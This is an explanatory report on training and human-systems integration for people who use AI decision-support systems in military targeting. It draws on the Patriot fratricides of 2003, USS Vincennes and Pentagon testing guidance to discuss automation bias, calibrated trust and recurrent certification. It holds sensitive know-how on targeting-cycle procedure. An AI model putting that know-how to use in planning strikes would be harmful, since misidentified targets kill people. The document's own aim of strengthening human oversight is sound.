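# Training and human-systems integration for operators of military AI decision-support systems

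## What these systems do and how people misuse their advice

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses artificial intelligence to give a person information, rankings or recommendations, and leaves the decision to that person. Armed forces use such software for supply, maintenance and war games. They also use it for targeting, which includes finding, checking, approving and striking a target, then assessing the result. According to press reports, both sides in Ukraine have used these systems for targeting, as has Israel in Gaza, where Lavender and Gospel drew most of the attention.

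Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, so a single false identification can kill immediately. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that with an AI-DSS, a false identification leads to harm only if people act on it. Much therefore depends on the operators, meaning everyone who works with the system's output or approves action on it, from analysts to commanders. How well they use the advice depends on their training and on how well the system fits them, and both can go out of date as software, data and staff change.

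*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates computer aids for commanders to the 1970s, when the early ones relied on intricate decision trees. A rule-based program returns the same output for the same input, and its user can learn the rule. For example, a simple formula gives an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*). A machine learning model instead extracts statistical patterns from large amounts of data. Nobody wrote these patterns down as rules, so people often have trouble following how an input led to an output. Without a formula to teach, an instructor can mostly teach where the model has worked and where it has failed, and that record changes whenever the model does.

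A system's output may describe (this object looks like a missile launcher), predict (it will move north tonight) or recommend (strike it first, with this weapon). These deserve different levels of trust. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. Predicting a missile's flight path is the first kind and predicting an enemy commander's plans is the second, but both predictions can appear on the same screen in the same typeface.

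### One nomination through the targeting cycle

*JP 3-60* (2018), a US Department of Defense manual for joint targeting, describes a cycle of six phases that can overlap and repeat. Other doctrines divide the process differently. In a hypothetical case, a drone films a long truck beside a warehouse.

In Phase 1, before the drone takes off, the commander sets the objectives, the target priorities, the criteria for identifying targets, and who may validate and approve them. AI can simulate how an adversary might respond, though Nadibaidze and colleagues found few details about such strategic uses.

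In phase 2, target development, the software does more. A vision model marks the truck in the video and labels it a missile launcher. Other models compare its position with radar tracks and intercepted radio traffic, and the system places it high on a ranked list. An analyst must decide whether the truck merits nomination. If so, the staff open an electronic target folder, which holds the intelligence, operational and legal information on the target, and develop the entry until it meets the standard for the candidate list. A language model may draft the summary.

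If the risk of mistaken identity is high, or civilians may also use the object, the commander can ask intelligence agencies to vet the candidate. Vetting is optional because checking every candidate would strain the agencies and leave less attention for the risky cases. Next, a board or similar body validates the candidate by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when and how a force may fire). A separate no-strike list holds protected places such as hospitals and schools. Software can instantly compare the truck's coordinates with that list, but the result may be wrong if the list is out of date. The commander then approves a final list of targets in order of priority.

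Phase 3 matches weapons to targets. An AI-DSS can propose a weapon after weighing the location, the weapon's likely effect and the expected harm to civilians. Trained and certified staff normally estimate the collateral damage, in this case the risk to anyone inside the warehouse, and the doctrine forbids them to decide on the strike from a number alone. In phase 4 commanders assign forces to the target, and they should also consider what intelligence they would lose by destroying it. Phase 5 is mission planning and the strike itself. Phase 6 assesses the result, and recognition software can help by comparing images from before and after the strike.

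If the truck starts its engine, the staff may have to do all this in less time. Dynamic targeting, the procedure for targets that were not picked up in time for the planned cycle, requires the same diligence but allows a less detailed picture of the target before the strike.

In either version, people have to check the identification, judge whether the strike is lawful, and approve it. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024), software output may legally inform a decision on whether a person or object is a lawful target, but it must not replace human judgement.

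That line doesn't specify how much each person sees. The analyst can replay the video, the board member reads a folder in which a vision model's uncertain output may appear as a typed sentence, and the commander may see little more than a row in a list. If two systems draw on the same drone feed, their agreement looks like confirmation but adds nothing. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. Training only commanders would therefore miss most of the places where errors can enter.

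### Fitting the system to its users

Human-systems integration (HSI) is the engineering and management work of fitting a system to the people who use it. *Human Systems Integration*, from the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since 2025), lists seven domains: manpower, personnel, training, human factors engineering, safety and occupational health, habitability, and force protection and survivability.

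Manpower is the number and mix of people. If software lifts a team's output from 50 nominations a day to 500 and the number of reviewers stays the same, each nomination gets a tenth of the attention. Personnel refers to the aptitudes and experience those people bring. An analyst who has looked at launchers for years can dispute the software's label, while a recruit chosen for computer skills may not know enough to do so. Training supplies what they lack, for instance through practice on nominations in which instructors have planted errors. Human factors engineering is the design of screens, controls and procedures around human abilities. A display might show the video frame and its date before it offers an approve button.

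The remaining domains also apply to software. Safety and occupational health covers accidents and harm to users, such as exhaustion after a twelve-hour shift watching strike footage. Habitability covers living and working conditions, such as a hot, bright tent in which a reviewer may miss a pale warning colour. Force protection and survivability covers the danger to the force from attack, including attack by its own side, so it includes cases where a model misclassifies a friendly truck as hostile.

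The department treats the domains of human-systems integration as interdependent and expects planners to make trade-offs among them. For example, a clearer display may shorten the training course, while a smaller staff may need a longer one. The department also aims for both the best total performance and the lowest cost of ownership, and these goals can conflict. Reviewers are paid in every year of a system's service, so cutting their number reduces spending immediately, but the errors that nobody catches may never be recorded.

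### Too much trust and too little

Over-reliance means relying on a system more than its performance in the task at hand warrants. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Working conditions can also cause over-reliance, which training will not fix. For example, a reviewer with thirty seconds and no access to the video will over-rely on the label even without automation bias.

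Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A reviewer makes a commission error by acting on wrong advice, such as approving a strike on what the software labeled a launcher when the video shows a mobile crane. Overlooking a real launcher because the software drew no box around it is an omission error. Omission errors are probably harder to train against, since nothing on the screen prompts a check.

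*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, finds both mistakes in studies of aviation and monitoring tasks with older automation. For AI, it describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled material with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and also when they had more favourable attitudes towards AI. The task was very different from work in a command post, so the size of the effect does not carry over. Effort probably matters there too, because checking a target means opening the folder and replaying the video, while approval may take one click. The report adds that the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability, all of which an armed force can change.

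Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a system's good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, treats aversion as potentially just as harmful in practice. The harm is easier to overlook. If an analyst rejects a correct label on a launcher and the launcher fires that night, investigators will look at the launcher before they look at the analyst's decision.

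The aim is calibrated trust, which means trusting a system as much as its reliability in the current conditions warrants. Sometimes that calls for near-total trust. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The same level of trust would be wrong for a vision model that was trained to recognize launchers in the desert and is now used to find them in snow. CSET warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data.

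Kahn concludes that placing a human in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk and can create a false sense of security. Nadibaidze and colleagues also warn that people can become "rubber stamps" in fast-moving situations. Kahn is more hopeful about the remedy. She thinks armed forces could manage the problem better than the commercial sector because they control their users through testing, doctrine and rigorous training, but her argument does not establish how many of them do manage it better.

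### A thousand nominations

All the numbers in this example are invented. A system sends a reviewer 1,000 nominations, of which 5 per cent are wrong: 50 wrong targets and 950 right ones. The reviewer can make two mistakes, approving a wrong target or rejecting a right one. (Targets that the system never flagged, the source of omission errors, stay outside the count.)

An over-trusting reviewer rejects 20 per cent of the 50 wrong nominations and 2 per cent of the 950 right ones, so 40 wrong targets pass and 19 right ones are lost. An averse reviewer rejects 90 per cent of the wrong nominations and 40 per cent of the right ones, so only 5 wrong targets pass but 380 right ones are lost. A calibrated reviewer rejects 80 per cent of the wrong nominations and 4 per cent of the right ones, so 10 wrong targets pass and 38 right ones are lost.

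The averse reviewer lets the fewest wrong targets through. Compared with the calibrated reviewer, the averse reviewer stops 5 more wrong strikes but also 342 more right ones. Someone who gives very heavy weight to avoiding each wrong strike might accept that trade-off. But the force will then look for those 342 targets by other means, which have their own error rate, or leave them in place, where they can shoot at its soldiers.

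The calibrated reviewer does better than the over-trusting one by spending more time on nominations from conditions unfamiliar to the model. Suppose 810 of the nominations come from familiar conditions, and 10 of these are wrong. The other 190 come from new terrain or bad weather, and 40 of them are wrong. The reviewer spends 5 minutes on each familiar nomination and rejects 4 of the 10 wrong ones and 8 of the 800 right ones. The reviewer spends about 31 minutes on each unfamiliar nomination and rejects 36 of the 40 wrong ones and 30 of the 150 right ones. The average across all nominations is 10 minutes. To divide time this way, the reviewer must be able to tell which conditions are unfamiliar to the model, and a course or a good display has to make that possible.

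If the time is halved to an average of 5 minutes, close checks on the 190 unfamiliar nominations would alone take more than all the time available. This example assumes that the over-trusting reviewer approves any nomination there is no time to check, and so finds half as many wrong targets as before. The averse reviewer rejects any such nomination, and now loses 60 per cent of the right targets. The calibrated reviewer can either make every check less thorough and find half as many wrong targets, or hold back all 190 unfamiliar nominations and spend the time on the rest.

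| Reviewer | Wrong approved, full time | Right lost, full time | Wrong approved, half time | Right lost, half time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trusting | 40 | 19 | 45 | 19 |
| Averse | 5 | 380 | 5 | 570 |
| Calibrated, thins out every check | 10 | 38 | 30 | 38 |
| Calibrated, holds back unfamiliar cases | 10 | 38 | 6 | 158 |

With no reviewer, 50 wrong targets would pass. The over-trusting reviewer in a hurry still lets 45 through, but the files will record a human decision on all 1,000 nominations. For the calibrated reviewer, the last two rows differ by 24 wrong strikes and 120 right targets. That difference is too large to leave the choice to a tired captain in the middle of the night, so commanders need to decide in advance what happens to nominations that nobody has had time to check.

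Review time can shrink even if nobody orders reviewers to hurry. If the software doubles the number of nominations and the staff stays the same, the time available for each one halves. Over 2,000 nominations, the calibrated reviewer who makes every check less thorough approves 60 wrong targets, six times the original 10. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* similarly argues that in real operations, using an AI-DSS to speed up phases of the targeting cycle risks encouraging over-reliance on unverified output.

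### Why a better system can be harder to check

Suppose engineers improve the system until only 0.5 per cent of its nominations are wrong, or 5 in 1,000. The calibrated reviewer still rejects 80 per cent of the wrong nominations and 4 per cent of the right ones, which now means rejecting 4 wrong nominations and about 40 right ones. Roughly half of this reviewer's objections were sound under the old system (40 of 78), but only one in eleven is sound under the new one (4 of 44). The reviewer and their colleagues will notice that nearly all the objections are false alarms, which gives the reviewer a strong reason to object less.

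Operators also get fewer chances to learn what an error looks like. Someone who reviews 40 nominations a day saw two wrong ones every day under the old system and sees one in a five-day week under the new one. Each check that finds nothing also makes the next one feel like a waste of time.

The improved system is still safer while conditions hold, since only 5 wrong targets would pass even without any review. The risk grows if conditions change and the error rate climbs back to 5 per cent while the reviewer keeps habits formed when errors were rare. If the reviewer has become as lax as the over-trusting one, 40 wrong targets in every 1,000 get through. The arithmetic shows only that people have a motive to slacken. Experiments on reliability and vigilance can measure how far they do.

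### Why one course may not last

An armed force needs to teach all this more than once, because the software, the data and the staff change after it first fields a system. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for recognising targets in drone footage, set out to use algorithms that engineers would constantly retrain on better data. An update can remove an error that operators had learned to expect and introduce one that they had not. The data also go out of date. The warehouse beside the truck, for example, may have become a clinic since the last survey. Staff rotate to other posts, and their successors learn both the system and the shortcuts from colleagues.

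Skills also fade when people stop using them. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6 per cent three months after AI support was introduced. This is a single study from medicine, but imagery analysts do a similar task when they pick faint shapes out of images, and an analyst who can no longer recognise a launcher unaided cannot check the system's label. The first training course still matters because, according to the same review, early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later, so a demonstration in which everything works may do lasting damage.

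CSET recommends thorough training in what a system can and cannot do, examinations for operators involved in lethal operations, and a continuous cycle of certification for whole units. This is expert advice that has not yet been proven to work. Certification on a fixed schedule would address staff turnover and fading skills well enough, but it proves little about whether operators can use a model that has changed since they were certified, so software updates and moves to a new theatre would also have to trigger retraining.

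## Patriot and Aegis: two air-defence accidents and the retraining that followed

Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one over Kuwait and one over Iraq. By then, the US Army had upgraded the Patriot air-defence system several times and given it a new mission. A Patriot battery combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its computer classifies radar tracks by criteria that engineers wrote, so it is simpler than the machine learning in a modern AI-DSS. But like AI-DSS operators, the crew had to decide whether to believe a label on a screen, and they had much less time than a targeting staff usually gets.

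### How crews came to use the automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's computer identifies and ranks threats, but the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode's logic to Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and more cluttered airspace, where a computer is more likely to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

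From 1988, engineers upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for an operator to control each step. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode and fired at Iraqi Scud missiles. Anecdotal reports described close calls with friendly aircraft, but no crew hit one, and the Army was very pleased with the system. It then reduced both the experience level of its crews and the amount of training they received. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 that set out the known risks of automation in air defence, and he urged the people developing the system and its training, without success, to be careful with automatic mode. The crews of 2003 therefore relied on automatic mode with less preparation than the crews of 1991.

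### The Tornado

The Army sent Patriot to the 2003 war to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

Late on 22 March (early on the 23rd in Kuwait), a Royal Air Force Tornado attack jet began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base after a mission over Iraq. Its flight profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The missile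 killed both men on board instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry, and its *Operations in Iraq* names the men as Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, the pilot, and Flight Lieutenant David Williams, the navigator.

The Board listed many contributory factors. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Board thought they should have been much more closely tailored to the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. With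 a wider view of the airspace, the crew would probably have had a better chance of recognising the jet as friendly.

Training was also on the list. The crew were fully trained by the Army's standard, but their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered generic threats but neglected the specific threats from Iraq and how to recognise false alarms. The Board judged that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, so the crew needed some reason to doubt the symbol before they could choose to wait, and their training had not given them one.

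US Central Command held its own inquiry, which found that the Patriot crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent. It attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Caplin (2004), the British minister who announced the RAF findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. Both inquiries found that the crew had obeyed the rules. A better transponder would have addressed the fault the American inquiry identified, but the British findings also called for different criteria, firing doctrine and training.

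### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone made it ready.

On 2 April this safeguard failed. By Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. The first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The jet went down near Karbala, and CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* identified the dead pilot as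 Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30.

Central Command's published summary differs from this account. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial repost of a news story and so a weaker source, quotes the summary as finding that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining launch status. In that version, two batteries misidentified the jet itself as an incoming missile, and both reported it to the command centre. If interference caused the track, as Hawley says, the second report may have added little confirmation, because the same interference could have misled both radars.

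Hawley also disagreed with an Army board's recommendation to reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. He considered this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what their training taught them. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) quotes a Central Command spokeswoman as saying that nobody faced discipline. The standby procedure was at most eleven days old and changed the meaning of an ordinary order. Crews need practice with a change like that as much as with new software.

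The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each shot. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to request approval. In under two weeks, commanders had gone from relying on Patriot too much to relying on it too little. In Hawley's view, the decision took Patriot out of the fight, and no one died as a result only because, by luck, no more ballistic missiles came.

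### Few missiles, many friends

The Defense Science Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days.

These figures give two very different error rates. Patriot destroyed two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in every 20,500. Hawley counts eleven engagements in all, so those two made up 18 per cent of engagements. If Iraq had fired 90 such missiles and the crews had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 2 per cent. An operator who sees a hostile symbol needs to know this second kind of rate, which depends on what else is flying and can get much worse without any change in the software.

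The Defense Science Board thought that the largely automatic operation, and the training to trust the software, were suited to a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to the war the crews fought. It wanted operators to have more control, which would require changing the software, displays and training together. It also criticised the very poor performance of the encrypted IFF. Exercises had exposed this weakness many times before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

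### Supervising a machine as a job in its own right

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. He worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley, Anna Mares and their colleagues spent most of that summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train and operate. They recommended that the Army redefine the operators' role so that their oversight was real, and that it develop more expert operators. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco worked out the second recommendation in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (2006).

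Hawley and colleagues describe the operator's job as supervisory control, in which the operator directs a computer and the computer directs the weapon. They argue that this differs from the old job and is often harder to prepare for. People are poor at watching a screen on which almost nothing happens. Operators must also override the computer when it is wrong, although the Army installed it because it was supposed to do the task better than they could. And they get less practice at judging the air picture for themselves, since the software filters the information before they see it. Hawley and colleagues left open whether operators should first learn the job on less automated equipment.

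Their standard for control requires operators to decide whether to shoot or hold fire through conscious problem-solving, rather than just going along with the system's recommendation. Hawley later complained that the military's requirement for "positive human control" had no clear definition, and that in practice a "warm body" at the console could satisfy it.

The Army's Board of Inquiry into the shootings had criticised Patriot training for teaching "rote drills" where the job required high-level judgement. Drills work for a task such as setting up a launcher, which has fixed steps that an instructor can time and check. In an air battle, the next step depends on what has just appeared, and several sequences may lead to an equally good result. An operator could pass every separate test and still not know how to fight a battle. The Board considered Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to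 such a limited standard" and asked the Army to reconsider how much expertise the system required.

Hawley and colleagues based their estimate of how much practice operators need on research on expert performance, which suggests that reaching even an entry level of expertise takes at least 5,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Other researchers put the figure at 10,000 hours. Only deliberate practice counts, in which a coach watches closely and explains why each decision was good or bad. Much of the unit training the team observed looked more like free play, with crews working through a scenario with little expert feedback.

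They then compared the time it took to qualify for several similar jobs:

| Job | Time to qualify | How the training works |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months | As little as 4 months of it on the job |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months | Maintenance fills over half of the initial 19-week course |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months | Periodic practical exams; anyone who fails comes off alert duty |
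| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | On-the-job training starts again after a move to another centre |

The American Patriot figures are estimates from conversations with experts, and the comparison covers only how long people trained, not whether Israeli crews made fewer mistakes. Hawley and colleagues say that neither the Israelis nor the air traffic authority necessarily had the right answer. The last column may matter more than the middle one. The Israeli exams repeat after certification, and a controller who moves to another centre has to qualify again for its airspace, though an experienced one may qualify faster. Under the same rule, a Patriot crew sent to the 2003 war would have had to show that it could tell Iraqi threats from the coalition aircraft around it.

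The Defense Science Board had called for retraining that used complex scenarios with surprises the crews hadn't been briefed on. Hawley and colleagues agreed but warned against just adding the events of 2003 to the drills, because the next failure would probably look different. They wanted operators to learn how reliable the automation was, why it failed and in which situations. Developers would therefore have to test the system to its limits and be "brutally honest" about the results. Even so, Hawley and colleagues weren't sure that well-prepared operators could adjust their trust from one situation to the next. Researchers have since studied this question in training experiments.

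Good training starts with an analysis of what the job involves, and the Defense Science Board had reported in 2003 that the Army rarely did this properly. Hawley and colleagues insisted that whenever a system takes on a mission it was not designed for, the job needs a fresh analysis rather than an updated version of the old task list. They gave Patriot's use against ballistic missiles as an example.

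### What the Army changed and what it left alone

By 2017 Hawley could report real changes. Perhaps the most important, he thought, was that the Army had accepted that the system was not always right. It had also increased oversight of engagement decisions. Instructors now used incidents like those of 2003 and taught trainees to query the system to confirm or refute its classifications.

Training had not become substantially longer, either at the schools or in the units. It was still shorter than research on expertise suggested was necessary for such a complex job, and the Army had not fully reversed the cuts in experience and training that followed the 1991 war. The new scenarios were useful, but the 2006 study's warning about partial remedies came close to describing them, because rehearsing the Tornado incident mainly prepares a crew for similar incidents.

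Hawley's explanation is mostly organisational. Success in 1991 made the Army complacent, and it ignored research and experience it already had, including postwar operational tests in which some of the same kinds of incident occurred. A technical specialist from the 2003 investigation told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. The 2006 study had also identified the obstacles to deeper expertise: training time, job progression, the branch's traditional methods and trainees' motivation. Adding a scenario to the training addresses none of these. Preparing an operator for two years instead of eight months affects every later posting, which may be why the easier changes came first.

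Hawley's account deserves some caution, because he is judging an organisation that had ignored his advice and he calls the essay a mostly personal story. He also became less hopeful about his own remedy. After 35 years with Patriot, he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system, and he thought reliable supervision might in many respects be unreasonable to expect of people. If he is right, longer courses would help only up to a point, and the Army would also have to give operators more time or more ways to step in. Patriot's automatic mode gave them few chances to influence a decision before launch.

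### USS Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis is a similar system for ships. On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the crew of USS Vincennes, one of the first ships to carry Aegis, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS Stark, the year before.

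*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET study (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), states that Aegis worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, while the crew reported a descending military aircraft. A system can measure whether an aircraft is climbing, but a person or the software has to infer whether it is civilian. In the study's description of Aegis, a sailor or the software gives each track an identity such as friend, unknown or hostile, and "airliner" is not among the examples.

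Kahn and colleagues rely on a 2018 magazine article by Anthony Tingle for both claims. They cite the military's formal 1988 investigation only for the circumstances of the fight. This is not enough evidence to say that Aegis recognised an airliner and informed the crew. It is safer to say only that, by their account, the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while the crew believed it was descending.

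If a screen had said "civilian" and the crew had ignored it, the remedy would be to build more trust in the system. But if the screens showed only an altitude and a radio reply, the crew needed practice and a clear display to read and combine these correctly under fire. Kahn and colleagues present Vincennes as a case of bias against automation, but they also mention a Navy research programme on decisions under stress that pointed to the design of the Aegis interface and to confirmation bias, the habit of fitting new information to an existing belief. A crew who expect an attack may misread a number without distrusting the machine that supplied it, so the accident is poor evidence of algorithm aversion.

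The Navy studied its training for more than ten years afterwards. According to Hawley and colleagues' summary of the results, Aegis operators needed to practise adapting their decisions to ambiguous situations, and ships had to train whole teams as well as individuals. On Vincennes, crew members could pass a mistaken report to one another, and training operators individually does little to prevent this.

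A team's skills fade when it stops practising together. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that investigators considered the incident entirely avoidable and blamed established patterns of miscommunication and oversight. The ship had operated with its carrier strike group on only seven of the preceding 45 days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). A shortage of tankers had also cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. Members of the watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return, a gap that could exist even if each of them held a valid individual qualification.

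### How the Army and the Navy shaped reliance

Kahn and colleagues compare the Army and the Navy because Patriot and Aegis offer nearly the same choices. Operators of either system can identify tracks by hand, let the software identify them, let it recommend targets, or let it fire unless someone intervenes. The services used these options differently. A 2002 Army manual made automatic engagement Patriot's default. Army training stressed drills, and Patriot's success in 1991 encouraged trust in the system. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, and they could do so by hand even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. Navy training material also warned that equipment such as IFF could fail.

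Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation can build automation bias into its doctrine, staffing and training, and the Patriot evidence supports this well. They report that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. The Army had kept a human decision in the procedure but trained operators to favour confirming the engagement. Hawley similarly argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

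The comparison's evidence on the Navy is weaker. The training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after Vincennes, so it can't show what the ship's crew had learned. It also tells sailors to send as many aircraft as possible to check a contact that gives no IFF reply, but to assume it is hostile if time is short. A crew following that rule might well have fired on the Tornado too. The missions also differed, since the Patriot batteries were waiting for ballistic missiles and Vincennes was in a gun battle. Without error rates for the two services, nobody can say from these accidents which approach is safer.

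They recommend that organisations review their policies as the technology changes, and they suggest that users may have to requalify. Both points apply directly to recurrent training, and Patriot's history supports them. The Army changed the system's mission, its software and the way crews used it, then sent people to war whose training had not kept up with those changes.

### From written rules to learned patterns

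Hawley maintains that these lessons still apply as technology improves, and he is probably right about the human side of the job. Long, quiet watches dull attention whether a rule or a neural network produces the label. As with older systems, a vision model that almost never mistakes a civilian truck for a launcher will still produce mostly false alarms if it scans enough trucks and very few launchers. An army can also still cut training after its software has performed well.

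Patriot's criteria were written down, which limits the comparison with machine learning models, because they have no such list. The RAF Board could examine Patriot's rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile and find them too broad. Engineers could then tighten the rules, and an instructor could warn crews that a friendly jet with a failed IFF might meet them while descending. Hawley and colleagues wanted operators to learn how reliable a system is, in which situations it fails, and why. For a machine learning model, the first two have to be tested again after each update, and the reasons for failure may remain partly unknown.

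However, the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado even though the system's rules were readable. The weakness could be found in the criteria, but the crew's training had not prepared them for it. An armed force that switches to a more transparent model without changing its training courses could repeat the mistake.

The accidents are also a poor guide to some parts of targeting. Patriot, unlike an AI-DSS, could launch a missile itself. The Tornado's crew died because of a judgement made in about a minute, while staff planning a strike may have hours or days to check a target. They also face errors that no Patriot crew had to catch and that develop more slowly, such as outdated database entries.

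## The Pentagon's rules for fitting AI to its users across the lifecycle

Four Pentagon documents partly determine whether the users of an AI-DSS could end up as poorly prepared as the Patriot crews of 2003. Three bind the department's staff, and the fourth is advisory. The strictest rules about changed software apply to weapons, so they don't cover much of the software that nominates targets.

### Advice from the AI office

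The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) published four frameworks for the test and evaluation (T&E) of AI, covering the model, systems integration, human-systems integration and operational testing. In the example of the truck beside the warehouse, a model test would measure how often the vision model labels launchers correctly in a set of images. A systems integration test would check that the labels still arrive correctly and on time once engineers connect the model to the drone feed and the target database. A human-systems integration test would check whether analysts catch the wrong labels. An operational test would put a whole staff through a realistic mission.

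A model that is right 95 per cent of the time can easily pass the model test, but the system fails its users if analysts approve every label, including the wrong ones. Separate frameworks make it harder to hide that failure behind a good accuracy score. But they are guidance, so a programme manager can field a system without following them.

CDAO said the frameworks aim to build trust in AI-enabled systems, which is at most half of what operators need from a test. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) is the Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing, which is done while engineers are still building a system. It lists the more careful goal of calibrated trust among the things to test, along with human-systems integration and human-machine teaming.

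### Measuring trust, workload and teamwork

Operators' answers about how much they trust a system may not match what they do with it. In a hypothetical example, two groups of analysts each review 100 nominations, 20 of them wrong, on different displays. The first group rates its trust at 6 out of 7 and approves 14 of the wrong nominations. The second group rates its trust at 4, approves only 4 of the wrong nominations and rejects 6 of the 80 right ones. A tester who relied on the questionnaire would choose the first display. By planting errors like these, testers can see which display helps people rely on the software when they should.

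Human-factors researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, as well as their own performance. The ratings can reveal problems that don't show up in the team's results. For example, a team may keep its error rate steady during a two-hour trial by working at a pace that nobody could sustain for a twelve-hour shift.

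To judge how well analysts and software work together, testers need to compare their joint performance with how each performs alone. If analysts correctly identify 80 per cent of vehicles alone, the software identifies 90 per cent alone, and together they identify 88 per cent, the team does better than the analysts but worse than the software. If they reach 95 per cent together, the analysts and software are catching some of each other's mistakes. Testers can also plant a doubtful label on an analyst's screen and check whether the doubt still appears in the target folder when it reaches the commander.

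The results of a single round of such tests quickly become outdated. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing should involve users throughout the lifecycle, and that traditional methods need adapting because AI systems require continued monitoring after deployment.

### The instruction on human-systems integration

DoD Instruction 5000.95, *Human Systems Integration in Defense Acquisition* (2022), is binding and has the widest reach of the four documents. It applies to all equipment the Department of Defense acquires, so it covers decision-support software as well as weapons. Programme managers must plan for the seven domains of human-systems integration, including training. Under a higher-level directive, 5000.01, which the department cites as the basis for its policy, this planning begins in the early stages of a programme.

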